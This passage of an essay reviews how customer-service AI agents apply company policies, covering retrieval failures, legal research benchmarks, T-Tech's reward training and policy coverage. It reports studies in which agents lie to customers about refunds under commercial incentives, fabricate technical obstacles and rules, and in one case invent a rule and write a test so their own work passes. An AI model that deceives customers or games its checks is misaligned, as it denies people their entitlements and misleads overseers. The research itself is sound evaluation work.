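| Section | Text |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | A Saver ticket is a ticket in booking class O or Q. |
| 4.1 | A passenger who cancels a ticket at least 24 hours before departure receives a full refund. |
| 9.4 | Section 4.1 does not apply to booking classes O and Q. |

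A customer writes, "I want to cancel my Saver ticket three days before departure. Will I get my money back?" The search returns the two best matches, which are section 4.1 (for cancelling, tickets and departure) and section 2.6 (for "Saver ticket"). It leaves out section 9.4, which shares no important word with the question. That section's embedding may not be close to the question's either, because it mentions neither refunds nor cancellation.

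The model therefore receives sections 2.6 and 4.1. It replies, "Yes. Under section 4.1, a passenger who cancels a ticket at least 24 hours before departure receives a full refund." The quotation is exact and the section supports the claim, so the answer will pass a grounding check even though the customer has no right to a refund.

The customer needed an answer that follows from the policy, but the check only tested whether it follows from the passage. Nothing in the output signals this problem. When Amazon's automatic translation mishandled the denied-boarding exception, it at least produced a verdict of Impossible, which signaled that something was wrong.

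Adding cross-references to each passage helps only if the software follows them in both directions. Section 4.1 does not mention section 9.4, so the software has to record that section 9.4 mentions section 4.1 and return the two together. This still fails if section 9.4 says only "booking classes O and Q have no cash value", because there is no reference to follow. For a short policy, it is safest to skip the search and give the model the whole text.

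### Commercial research tools in 2024

Legal research tools were an early large-scale test of retrieval. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues asked three of them 202 questions, including bar exam problems, questions about disagreements between courts and recently overturned cases, and questions with false premises. They registered the questions before testing and graded the answers by hand. An additional grader agreed with the original grades on 85 percent of a sample.

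| Tool | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low largely because it gave many incomplete answers, meaning refusals or correct answers without citations. Nearly half of its remaining answers were hallucinations, compared with a similar share for Westlaw and about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

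In several errors, the tool left out a limit or exception. Ask Practical Law AI explained when a court can admit a dying person's statement as evidence and added that the rule could in theory apply to any case, but the federal rule covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the decision in which the state's supreme court had struck it down.

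Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20 percent of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28 percent of Lexis+ AI's and 61 percent of Westlaw's. (A hallucination could have several causes.) A good grounding check could in principle catch many of Westlaw's errors, since the tool had often found relevant text but reasoned incorrectly from it. The check would help less with Lexis+ AI, whose errors more often began with the search.

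The researchers chose hard questions, so these rates probably overstate how often the tools failed in ordinary use. The results are also dated. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. It also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool.

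### More recent measurements

Afane and colleagues' main test, published in March 2026, covers newer tools from the same two companies. It has 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state lets people start a business while receiving benefits. The Department of Labor's tables served as the answer key. In the results below, precision is the share of "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of existing provisions that the tool found.

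| System | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Best RAG system from an earlier study | 66 | 57 | 81 |
| Westlaw AI | 58 | 50 | 91 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64 | 69 | 29 |
| STARA | 83 | 76 | 87 |
| STARA, with the answer key corrected | 92 | 94 | 89 |

About half of Westlaw AI's "yes" answers claimed a provision that was not in the answer key. When asked whether Alaska could deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, it answered yes and cited provisions on food stamp debts and child support, none of which allows the deduction. Lexis+ AI made far fewer errors of this kind but missed most of the provisions that exist. When the researchers asked it a set of 24 questions about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66 to 83 percent.

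The comparison favours STARA somewhat. Some of the researchers had helped build it, and they fully corrected the answer key only for STARA's results. For the commercial tools, they checked three types of question and found that 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent inventions were real provisions. If that share were the same across all question types, a full correction would raise Westlaw AI's accuracy by at most about four points. Westlaw also limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave the other tools.

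STARA's remaining errors are relevant to any company with an untidy rulebook. It reported a Michigan method for calculating benefits that is still in the state's code but applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. The question had not specified whether expired rules counted. STARA also missed rules that exist only in regulations, because it searched only statutes. It is also slow, taking about 3.3 hours to answer one question about all fifty states, or 50 minutes with four tasks running at once.

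*VLAIR*, a benchmarking study published by Vals AI in October 2025, is more favourable to AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 research questions without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialist tools averaged 80 percent for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, and scored six points higher for the quality of their sources. All four beat a group of lawyers working without AI. However, vendors could withdraw before publication, and the market leaders were all missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The questions also often specified where to search, which made retrieval easier.

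Court records show that the problem persists, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Afane and colleagues examined an earlier count of just over 400 cases and found that most incidents came from general chatbots rather than legal research platforms.

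### Finding the right housing statute

Studies of finished products can't always separate a failed search from a misreading. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) measured the search directly in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*. They took 6,853 yes-or-no questions about housing law that legally trained researchers had already answered with citations, and built a collection of about 1.8 million statute passages. For each question, the software searched only the relevant state's statutes, which ranged from about 11,000 to 156,000 passages.

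BM25 put at least one of the cited statutes in its top ten results for 41 percent of the questions. E5-large-v2, a dense search model, did so for 51 percent. When all of the cited statutes had to be in the top ten, the figures fell to 18 and 24 percent. This stricter measure is somewhat harsh, because a few of the cited statutes may not bear on the exact question, but it is closer to what an agent needs when a rule and its exception are in different places.

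The search is difficult because tenants and legislatures use different words. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write out the legal issue and the rules that might apply, then added this text to the search. BM25's success rate rose by about ten points and E5-large-v2's by two. A larger dense model already performed well and did not improve.

They also tested whether retrieval improved the final answers. GPT-4o-mini got about 48 percent right with no passage, 72 percent with retrieved statutes, and 69 percent with notes that GPT-3.5 had made up in place of any statute. The made-up notes helped almost as much as the law. These models are old, but the result shows that a rise in accuracy after retrieval does not prove that the model relied on the retrieved text.

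### Letting the agent do the searching

A single search can miss text that the model later turns out to need. An agent can instead search, read a section, find a reference in it and search again. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) tested this method, which they call Deontic Agentic Reasoning, on the hard problems from DeonticBench. They saved the statute as a file and let each model inspect it with command-line tools such as grep, which finds lines containing a given word. The models could also run Python to do arithmetic. For comparison, they also tested each model with the full statute in its prompt.

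The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 35 hard problems that ask for an amount of tax. The agents ran in Terminus-KIRA, software that passes commands and results back and forth and discourages models from submitting unfinished work.

| Model | Statute in the prompt | Agent searching the statute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36 | 54 |
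| Qwen3.5-397B | 53 | 77 |
| Kimi K2 | 8 | 23 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34 | 11 |

The researchers conclude that searching helps frontier models and harms weaker, open-weight ones, but the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B scored highest, and Kimi K2 also improved. Some of the decline in other open-weight models may be due to slowness, since about a quarter of the open-weight models' runs in Terminus-KIRA, across all the tasks, hit a ten-minute limit and were counted as wrong. On yes-or-no questions about the same tax statute, none of the open-weight models did worse as agents, while GPT-5.2 did slightly worse.

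It's also unclear how much of GPT-5.2's improvement came from searching. The tax statute is only about 6,000 tokens, so it fits easily in a prompt, and the prompted model had all the text the agent had. But the agent could also calculate in Python and work through the problem over many turns. The researchers set the GPT models' reasoning effort to none, which probably made the extra turns more useful.

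The airline results have a more serious problem. The scores without searching should roughly match those that Dou and colleagues published with DeonticBench, but for some models they are wildly different:

| Model | Policy in the prompt, as published with DeonticBench (%) | Policy in the prompt, as reported in *DAR* (%) | Agent searching the policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 28.4 | 86.3 | 88.9 |
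| GPT-5.2 | 29.9 | 2.5 | 36.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

Searching raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by 60 points over its DeonticBench score, but GPT-5.2's by only six, which could be chance. Compared with the scores in *DAR*, the gains were three points for GPT-5.1 and 34 for GPT-5.2. Different reasoning settings might explain part of this, but they are unlikely to have shifted two similar models' scores so far in opposite directions. Kimi K2's 9.0 looks like 0.9 with a misplaced decimal point. GPT-5.2's 2.5 matches the score DeonticBench gives it for writing a program without examples, so someone may have copied the wrong figure. Until the researchers explain the differences, the airline results are poor evidence for or against searching. GPT-5.2's gain on tax is more reliable, because its baseline in DeonticBench was even lower, at 20.7 percent.

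### Could stronger models make encoding unnecessary?

A defender of retrieval can reply that most of these failures came from old models. Xiao and Cai's results support this, since the newer models they tested did far better on the tax problems without a solver than Policy-as-Logic did with its incomplete encoding. If a model can read a refund policy as well as a careful employee, a company has little reason to spend hours encoding the policy and more hours keeping the encoding up to date.

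This seems quite plausible for a short policy. The whole text fits in the prompt, so the agent cannot miss section 9.4 because of a failed search, though it could still overlook it. With a large rulebook, the agent has to find every definition and exception that affects the case. The *DAR* tests provide little evidence about whether an agent can do this, because their files were short. The researchers expect much longer statutes to need a separate retrieval system.

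The collection of texts would also have to be complete and current. Better reading will not help an agent that has last year's policy or needs a rule that staff apply but nobody has written down, such as which of an airline passenger's bags are free.

The agent would also have to give two customers with the same facts the same answer, however they word the question. A solver does this once it has the facts. Not every new model improves in every respect, either. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a finding that GPT-5.1 made up citations more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

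Claims that no rule exists need particular care because an agent can't support them with a quotation. It can support "you must pay a fee" by quoting the fee, but to support "there is no fee for this" it must have read everything relevant. When Afane and colleagues checked STARA's errors, they could look up the statute behind each "yes" but had nothing to look up for a wrong "no".

Stronger models would also make policies cheaper to encode. A model that identifies every exception when it reads a policy can probably also write those exceptions into a program. A company would then have to choose between trusting the model to read the policy correctly thousands of times a day and having it translate the policy into code once, with people paid to check the translation.

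## The case for training agents to state only what they can support

Retrieval gives a model the right text, and a grounding check can catch some of what the model adds to it. Neither changes what the model tends to write. An agent that has read the whole refund policy can still state a rule the policy doesn't contain, because the rule sounds plausible or suits the company. People who favour training conclude that the agent has to learn to state only what its evidence supports. This would also reduce the need for strict checkers, which hold back many correct answers to stop a few wrong ones.

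### What human operators know and the agent doesn't

The most detailed evidence comes from a bank's customer support. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the technology company T-Tech trained an agent to answer questions about a referral scheme, which pays customers a bonus for bringing in a friend.

The company's archive of replies by human operators was the obvious training material, but the researchers audited it first. An AI agent called Walker split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and looked for support for each one in the documents and customer records the new agent would be able to see. It found full support for 74.8 percent of the claims, and only 54.8 percent of the replies contained no unresolved claims.

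A manual review suggested that the operators had mostly not made things up, and were wrong in at most about 5 percent of the examples it covered. About half of the unsupported claims concerned a particular customer's case, where the agent's records were missing or incomplete. The rest stated general rules or procedures that the documents left out. Walker was also designed to err toward reporting gaps. In a test on 100 examples, about a third of the gaps it reported weren't real, and it missed a tenth of the real ones. If those rates held for the whole archive, the true share of supported claims would be a little over 80 percent.

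Even so, the audit shows a problem with training models to imitate operators. An operator who writes "your bonus will arrive on Friday" may have just read the date in a payment system, but a model that learns to write the same sentence without access to that system learns to guess the date.

Results from ByteDance fit this explanation. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a commercial model on reasoning and answers derived from the company's best support staff, and its hallucination rate on their tests rose from 23.7 to 43.9 percent. The rate fell below its starting point, to 19.7 percent, only after a final stage that penalised hallucinations and risky statements, such as promising too much. Two smaller open-weight models showed the same pattern. GPT-5.2, without any of this training, hallucinated slightly less than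 the trained commercial model (16.5 percent) but made risky statements far more often, in 40.6 percent of the relevant tests against 8.7 percent.

T-Tech also used the unsupported claims to fix its documents. One operator had mentioned a 96-hour wait for a status update. Walker could not find this rule anywhere, so an editor added it. When no document contained an answer, editors asked the team responsible. The editing took about five days. Any of the three approaches would need similar work, since an agent can't support a claim with a rule that nobody has recorded.

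### What the reward pays for

The researchers then trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, by reinforcement learning on 4,270 past conversations. The model made eight attempts at each reply, a formula scored them, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. For an ordinary written answer, the formula is:

*R* = min(1, *p* × (0.3 + 0.7*c*) + *r*) × *w* × *t*

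- *p* scores how well the evidence that the agent gathered in that conversation supports the facts in its answer. The researchers call this precision, though it applies to the claims in an answer and not to a checker's approvals. An answer that states no facts can score at most 0.6.
- *c* is coverage, the extent to which the answer includes the operator's claims, counting only those that the audit verified. It can't exceed a separate score for addressing what the customer wanted, except that an honest refusal of an unanswerable request counts as at least 0.5.
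- *r* is a bonus for looking things up. It equals 0.2 × *p* × the share of the relevant document sections that the agent retrieved. The researchers added it because earlier versions had almost stopped searching.
- *w* falls from 1 towards 0.4 as the answer breaks more rules of good service, such as the rule against telling an invited friend what the inviter will earn.
- *t* is 1 unless the agent's output is very long or malformed.

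Language models do most of the scoring. The core of the formula, *p* × (0.3 + 0.7*c*), replaced a more usual way of combining two scores, the harmonic mean, 2*pc*/(*p* + *c*). Three possible answers show why this matters:

| Answer | *p* | *c* | Harmonic mean | Final core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the operator's points, all supported | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| All of the operator's points, plus some inventions | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
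| A supported fact that the operator didn't mention | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Replacing the harmonic mean with the final core shifts the highest reward from the answer that contains inventions to the incomplete but honest one. With the bonus and rule penalty unchanged, this switch cut the share of answers with faults from 17.2 to 12.3 percent.

### Fewer inventions and more answers

The researchers tested each version on 500 past conversations that the bank's older bot had failed to handle. GPT-5.5 judged the results and flagged an answer if it made an unsupported statement, distorted the evidence or broke a response rule. Instead of answering, the agent could ask a question, pass the customer to an operator or leave the conversation, so the table includes how often it answered and how often its response addressed the customer's need.

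| Agent | Answers flagged (%) | Need addressed (%) | Gave an answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B before training | 68.6 | 89.0 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5 | 86.0 | 71.7 |
| Qwen, trained to imitate GPT-5.5 | 13.6 | 80.4 | 60.2 |
| Qwen, rewarded for precision alone | 24.8 | 61.8 | 77.6 |
| Qwen, rewarded for coverage alone | 76.7 | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| Qwen, rewarded for their harmonic mean | 32.5 | 68.3 | 81.2 |
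| Qwen, final reward | 8.6 | 71.5 | 88.9 |

The agent rewarded only for precision was less useful than the one also rewarded for coverage. It gave fewer answers and addressed the customer's need less often. This is unsurprising, since the easiest way to avoid unsupported claims is to say very little. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect, because nothing discouraged the agent from adding claims of its own.

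The final reward did better than precision alone on all three measures. Much of the improvement came from work on *w*. Quality assessors read 674 answers and described their faults, such as confusing the inviter with the friend. The researchers turned the most common complaints into ten specific checks. They then replaced a general score for rule-following with these checks and a penalty for missing the customer's point. This lowered the share of flagged answers from 12.3 to 8.1 percent and raised the share of needs addressed from 60.5 to 70.5 percent.

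On this test, 8.6 percent of the final agent's answers had a fault, against 13.6 percent for the agent that learned by imitating GPT-5.5. But the final agent also answered more customers. In 100 conversations, it would give about 89 answers and the imitator about 60, and each would give about 8 faulty ones. The final agent's advantage is therefore about 29 more answers without a fault, with hardly any reduction in the number of faulty ones. However, it addressed the customer's need less often than the imitator did.

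Training changed the mix of faults more than the total. Answers that relied on outside knowledge fell from 6.0 percent for the imitator to 0.8 percent for the final agent, and rule violations fell from 12.2 to 6.3 percent, but distortions of real evidence fell only from 10.2 to 8.0 percent. Stoianov and colleagues give a constructed example of a distortion, in which the agent finds the rule that a status updates within 96 hours and tells the customer that the *bonus* will arrive within 96 hours. Training seems to have nearly eliminated rules with no source, like Cursor's device limit, but it did much less to reduce errors like Air Canada's, where most of the answer is true and a detail is wrong.

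These rates depend on the judge. GPT-5.5 also scored the answers during training, so the agent may have learned what it tends to score highly. Another company's model, Kimi K3, flagged only 1.5 percent of the final agent's answers and 4.5 percent of the imitator's. All four judges tested ranked the two agents in the same order.

### The right passages made almost no difference

The best evidence for changing the agent's behaviour comes from a test on 207 conversations that required the company's documents. When the researchers replaced the trained agent's search results with the correct passages, the share of flagged answers fell only from 8.3 to 8.2 percent. When they gave GPT-5.5 the entire document collection, its rate fell from 17.5 to 17.1 percent. Almost all of the remaining faults must have come from how the models used the text they had.

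T-Tech's result applies to the many companies whose rulebooks are short enough that finding the right page is easy. The bank's documents come to about 47,000 tokens, which a model can read in one go, and the agent's training had already rewarded it for finding the relevant sections. The result wouldn't hold everywhere. In 2024, poor retrieval contributed to nearly half the hallucinations of Lexis+ AI, which had to search a vast legal library.

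### The live trial

T-Tech randomly assigned 19,118 customers to one of five systems for nine days. The older bot, which followed a fixed script, closed 63.3 percent of conversations without a human operator. The imitator closed 82.2 percent, the final agent 84.4 percent and GPT-5.5 85.2 percent.

Assessors reviewed 800 conversations from each trained agent without knowing which agent had produced them. They found critical errors in 0.9 percent of the final agent's conversations and 3.1 percent of the imitator's. Unsupported factual claims, serious or not, appeared in 0.6 percent of the final agent's answers and 5.0 percent of the imitator's. These last two figures are close to the benchmark's rates for outside knowledge (0.8 and 6.0 percent), which supports the conclusion that training mainly stopped the agent from stating facts without a source.

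A fifth system learned to match the style of the operators' best replies. It scored well on the researchers' measure of style, but it closed only 78.6 percent of conversations and made critical errors in 2.8 percent.

The company then compared the final agent with the older bot for eight days, in about 17,500 conversations each. The agent closed 80.8 percent without an operator, against 63.3 percent for the bot. A conversation may close because the customer gave up, but fewer of the agent's customers came back within 48 hours (28.9 against 34.1 percent). Assessors found critical errors in 0.7 percent of 722 reviewed segments, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3 to 1.6 percent. Smaller mistakes were much more common. In the first weeks after launch, assessors recorded some kind of error in 12 percent of 13,615 consultations.

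This is the strongest result for any of the three approaches in real use, but the researchers didn't publish critical-error rates for GPT-5.5, which closed slightly more conversations than their own agent. T-Tech wanted a model that it could run itself at lower cost, but a company willing to rent a leading model can't tell from this trial how much safety it would gain from the training. The agent could only look things up, so the trial also doesn't show how such training works for an agent that can pay refunds.

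### Knowing the rule and denying it

T-Tech's agent had no reason to mislead anyone, but an agent whose instructions include a target for keeping refunds down might have one. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced a benchmark, KnownLieBench, to test how agents behave under such incentives. It has 112 cases in eight areas of customer service, including refunds, insurance claims and debt collection. The written policy entitles the customer to a remedy in 64 of the cases but not in the other 48.

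The test is designed to distinguish errors caused by ignorance of the policy from those caused by pressure. Before each conversation, the researchers give the model the policy and the customer's record and ask what the customer is entitled to, with no customer present and nothing at stake. They count only the cases the model gets right. The same model then reads a private note about the company's interests and talks to a simulated customer. In the refund cases, the note describes a cash refund as a loss on the agent's own record and instructs it to avoid one "by any means available to you in the conversation", without mentioning lying. In a third condition, the researchers instruct the agent to deny the remedy and give a false reason.

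The researchers tested 18 models. The table shows how often some of them made false claims to customers who had a valid entitlement, averaged over three levels of initial customer trust.

| Model | No incentive (%) | Incentive only (%) | Told to deny (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 36.8 |
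| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 12.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.5 | 37.5 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1 | 53.1 | 86.4 |

Across all 18 models, the average was about 24 percent with the incentive alone and 69 percent with an instruction to deny. Without an incentive, no model with a reported figure exceeded 2.1 percent. Since the policy and the customer's entitlement were the same in each condition, ignorance can't explain the difference. Better retrieval wouldn't help such an agent, because it already has the text and has shown it can interpret it.

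Several details make the 24 percent less alarming. The private note nearly orders the agent to withhold something the customer is entitled to, by whatever method it chooses, and few companies would put that in writing. The preliminary question also covers only the entitlement, so a false claim about a fee or deadline counts as a lie even though nobody checked whether the model could give the correct one. For 15 of the models, the researchers recalculated the rate using only conversations in which the agent never mentioned the correct remedy, and it fell from 21.9 to 14.7 percent. KnownLieBench is more useful for comparing models under pressure than for estimating how often deployed agents lie.

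In seven of the eight areas, 82 to 96 percent of the lies involved a policy that the agent had made up or misstated. In debt collection, where agents relied more on threats and delays, the share was 48 percent. But these percentages combine 2,951 lies from agents instructed to deceive with 1,049 from agents that had only an incentive. The instructions included sample replies with made-up policies, such as a special settlement process for accounts that are closing, and lies told without instructions involved false policies less often. The share for agents under commercial pressure alone is therefore probably lower.

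Simulated customers didn't reliably catch the lies. Among the 11 models that lied most under the incentive, customers who began with little trust in the agent caught 72 percent of the lies, while those who began with a lot of trust caught 32 percent.

### Can training remove the temptation?

The researchers also tried training the models not to lie. They collected conversations by Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model, kept those in which the customer got the correct remedy, and trained the model to imitate them. Its rate of false claims under the incentive fell from 51 to 40 percent, the only clear reduction among the methods they tried. Training on comparisons of good and bad conversations produced a smaller drop that could be chance, and a short run of reinforcement learning changed almost nothing. The rate for the larger Qwen3.5-27B also fell, from 21 percent to 17 or 18, but the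 test was too small to confirm an effect.

Researchers trained a model on conversations that a judge had sorted by whether the agent lied. The trained model didn't clearly lie less often when it had an incentive. In conversations without an incentive, its few lies succeeded 76 or 77 percent of the time, up from 41 percent, whether the researchers had selected conversations for honesty or for deception. A company that measured only how often its agent lied would have missed this increase.

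These experiments alone are weak support for training, because they used little data and changed only a small set of added parameters. The differences between finished models are better evidence. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, made no false claims under the incentive, while the much more capable DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in about half of its conversations. Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse than its predecessor. General ability doesn't explain this pattern, so the developers' training probably does, though the benchmark doesn't show which part of that training is responsible.

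### Agents with no honest way out

Conflicting instructions can also create pressure. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) tested bank agents based on GPT-4o whose instructions made it impossible to do what the customer asked. For example, an agent might have to help with billing while the software prevented it from opening the billing page. Another language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then added restrictions in stages, each meant to increase the pressure or rule out another honest response.

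In 360 turns across the first four stages, the agent fabricated no technical obstacles. It revealed data it should have withheld, stepped out of its role or sent the customer elsewhere. After the researchers removed the billing data and forbade it to step out of its role, it began to attribute the delay to a slow "hand-off" between the customer records and a billing module that did not appear in its instructions. It fabricated obstacles in six of eight longer sessions under the tighter restrictions.

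The researchers report no fabrication in the stage before that, but they also mention that the agent had already begun to cite "audit restrictions" that appeared nowhere in its instructions. Those restrictions were invented rules, so the researchers probably started counting too late. But earlier stages had allowed the agent to offer plausible explanations and hinted at this kind of excuse, so the fabrications are less spontaneous than they look.

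The agent used the correct billing figures if it received them before it had fabricated anything, but ignored them after three or more turns of fabrication. The evidence comes from six single trials with one old model. Rodríguez and colleagues suspect that training for consistency makes it hard for a model to retract what it has made up, and they doubt that more examples of honest refusals would be enough. They also suggest training agents on impossible situations in which the correct response is an honest admission, which seems well worth trying.

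A simpler remedy is to let the agent respond honestly when it can't help. One of the five bank agents, a compliance officer, could say in character that it wasn't authorised to comment. It fabricated nothing under restrictions that led the other four to fabricate. T-Tech's agent could always pass the customer to an operator. Training an agent to state only what it can support won't work well if its instructions forbid it to admit that it can't help.

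### Hearing a duty in every "must"

Agents sometimes invent rules by misreading advice as a requirement, even when they have the text and no motive to distort it. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked language models whether everyday sentences expressed an obligation. GPT-4o said yes to 2 percent of the plain sentences and to 98 percent after the researchers added words such as "must", "ought to" or "should". People reacted less strongly to these words. On a scale from 0 to 5, their average rating of the sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

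An agent with this bias might tell a customer without a receipt that a return is impossible when the shop's policy only recommends that customers "should keep the receipt", though the study doesn't quite show that this would happen. Its main question was whether a sentence was "deontic", and a linguist might reasonably say yes to any sentence that tells someone what they must do. When the researchers asked whether a sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o said yes to almost none of the everyday ones, with or without the added words, though some other models still did. The added words also had no consistent effect on 110 problems about people who couldn't fulfil a duty. Giving models four worked examples and asking them to explain their reasoning cut the average share of everyday sentences they misjudged from 88 to 28 percent, so much of the bias can be corrected without training.

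Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models draw the right conclusions from obligations and permissions. GPT-4o got 84 percent of the simpler problems right, and 97 percent after seeing an example of each pattern. Its most surprising weakness was in inferring "may" from "must", which is valid in standard deontic logic. In the paper's example, GPT-4o was told that a person must look after their health, and it declined to conclude that the person "can choose to" do so. But this seems sensible, since "can choose to" suggests that the person may also choose not to.

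GPT-4o also did comparatively badly on a type of problem that matters more for customer service. Suppose that first-year students must submit assignments and Mia isn't a first-year student. It would be a mistake to conclude that Mia has no assignments to submit, because another rule might require them. An airline's agent that made the same mistake could read that Saver tickets carry a change fee, see that a passenger has a different ticket, and promise a free change that no rule grants. The model's accuracy on the simpler problems also fell from 94 percent when the statements agreed with common sense to 72 percent when they contradicted it, which suggests that an agent may be less reliable when a company's policy is unusual.

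Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes. But the mistakes point to a limit of T-Tech's method, which uses a language model to judge whether the evidence supports each answer. If that model also reads "should" as "must", training will reward the agent for inventing a requirement.

### Rates and guarantees

The main objection to training is that it reduces errors but can't guarantee there will be none. If T-Tech's agent makes critical errors in 0.7 percent of conversations, about 70 in every 10,000 will contain one, and the company won't know in advance which. A solver, by contrast, draws only conclusions that follow from the encoded policy and the facts it receives.

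Defenders of training can reply that this guarantee is conditional too. It depends on encoding the policy and translating the customer's case correctly, and language models usually do at least one of these jobs. Amazon's checker and Policy-as-Logic both made mistakes in tests even though their solvers reasoned correctly, so customers still face an error rate, as they do with a trained agent.

The reply is right about certainty, but the solver still has two advantages. People can review and correct an encoded policy, but they can't read a trained model's parameters to find out what it will say about refunds. A trained agent's error rate may also change with its instructions, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's did in KnownLieBench. A company that tested that model under neutral instructions and then added a target for reducing refunds would have had no warning of the change. The new target wouldn't alter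 the encoded rules, although it could still affect a model that extracts the facts or writes the final reply.

T-Tech's evidence comes from an eight-day comparison and about five weeks of monitoring. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how the agent will perform when the product's rules change. A company that relies on training would therefore have to test its agent again after each change to the rules, the model or the instructions, with people reading a sample of real conversations.

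## How much of a rulebook each method can cover

T-Tech's editors spent about five days adding rules that the company's documents lacked. Encoding or indexing the old documents would have preserved the same gaps. When someone claims that a method covers a rulebook, they may mean any of these:

- **Written rules:** the share of an organization's rules that someone has written down.
- **Represented rules:** the share of the written rules that the method can express, whether in logic or as searchable passages.
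- **Answered questions:** the share of users' questions that the method then answers correctly.

The share of written rules that an encoding covers can differ a lot from the share of questions for which it contains every rule needed. Suppose an airline has 100 rules, of which staff have written down 90 and encoded 81. The encoding covers 90 percent of the written rules. But if each question depends on three of the 100 rules, chosen at random, the encoding contains all three for only about 53 percent of questions. Real questions cluster around a few common rules, so the true share could be much higher, or lower if a common exception is missing.

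### Rules that nobody wrote down

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents could build a customer service agent for a company with scattered rules. The researchers started with complete policies for an airline, a retailer, a telecoms company and a bank, and split them into 3,328 separate facts, such as the amount of a fee. They then spread the facts across the sorts of records companies keep, including handbooks, emails, support transcripts, screenshots and recordings. The text files alone came to over 5.5 million tokens.

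Some records disagree. A later email may change a decision without mentioning the earlier one, so the coding agent has to use the dates and content to work out which applies. In some tasks, the researchers removed facts from the records and gave them only to a simulated client, a language model playing the company's representative. The client held 144 facts in all, including about one in six of the facts in the three smaller policies.

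Each finished agent then served simulated customers. It passed a conversation if it gave the customer the right information and made the right changes to the company's database. The table compares agents built by the best coding agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, with agents built by an expert who already knew every rule and worked with a model.

| Company | Facts in the policy | Tasks | Built by Claude Opus 5 (% passed) | Built by the expert (% passed) |
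|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 85 | 6 | 56 | 82 |
| Retailer | 119 | 6 | 73 | 84 |
| Telecoms | 155 | 6 | 48 | 94 |
| Bank | 2,969 | 35 | 6 | 80 |
| All tasks | 3,328 | 53 | 24 | 82 |

Two thirds of the tasks involve the bank, so its low scores pull the average down. When a task covered the bank's whole policy, each coding agent opened fewer than 80 of roughly 1,700 files and relied on keyword searches for the rest. The agents they built passed one conversation in 93.

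The coding agents also rarely questioned the client. Where the client held some of the rules, the agents they built averaged 16 percent when the coding agent had asked nothing and 50 percent when it had asked at least four questions. The tasks that prompted more questions may have been easier, though. One coding agent searched three times for a memo about a minimum funding amount, gave up and submitted its work, although the client would have told it the figure ($2,500) if asked.

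Another coding agent couldn't find a slide deck that the records cited, so it made up the rule. It then wrote a test for that rule and adjusted its customer service agent until the test passed. A company that looked only at the test results would have had no reason to suspect the rule.

The scores reflect more than knowledge of the rules, since an agent could also lose marks by overspending its budget or mishandling faults in the company's software. But the benchmark is easier than real work in one important way, because every rule was in at least one record or known to the client, and the researchers checked that the records were consistent enough to give a definite answer. Real companies' records aren't guaranteed to be this complete or consistent, and T-Tech's audit found full support for only about three quarters of its operators' claims.

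### Turning written law into code

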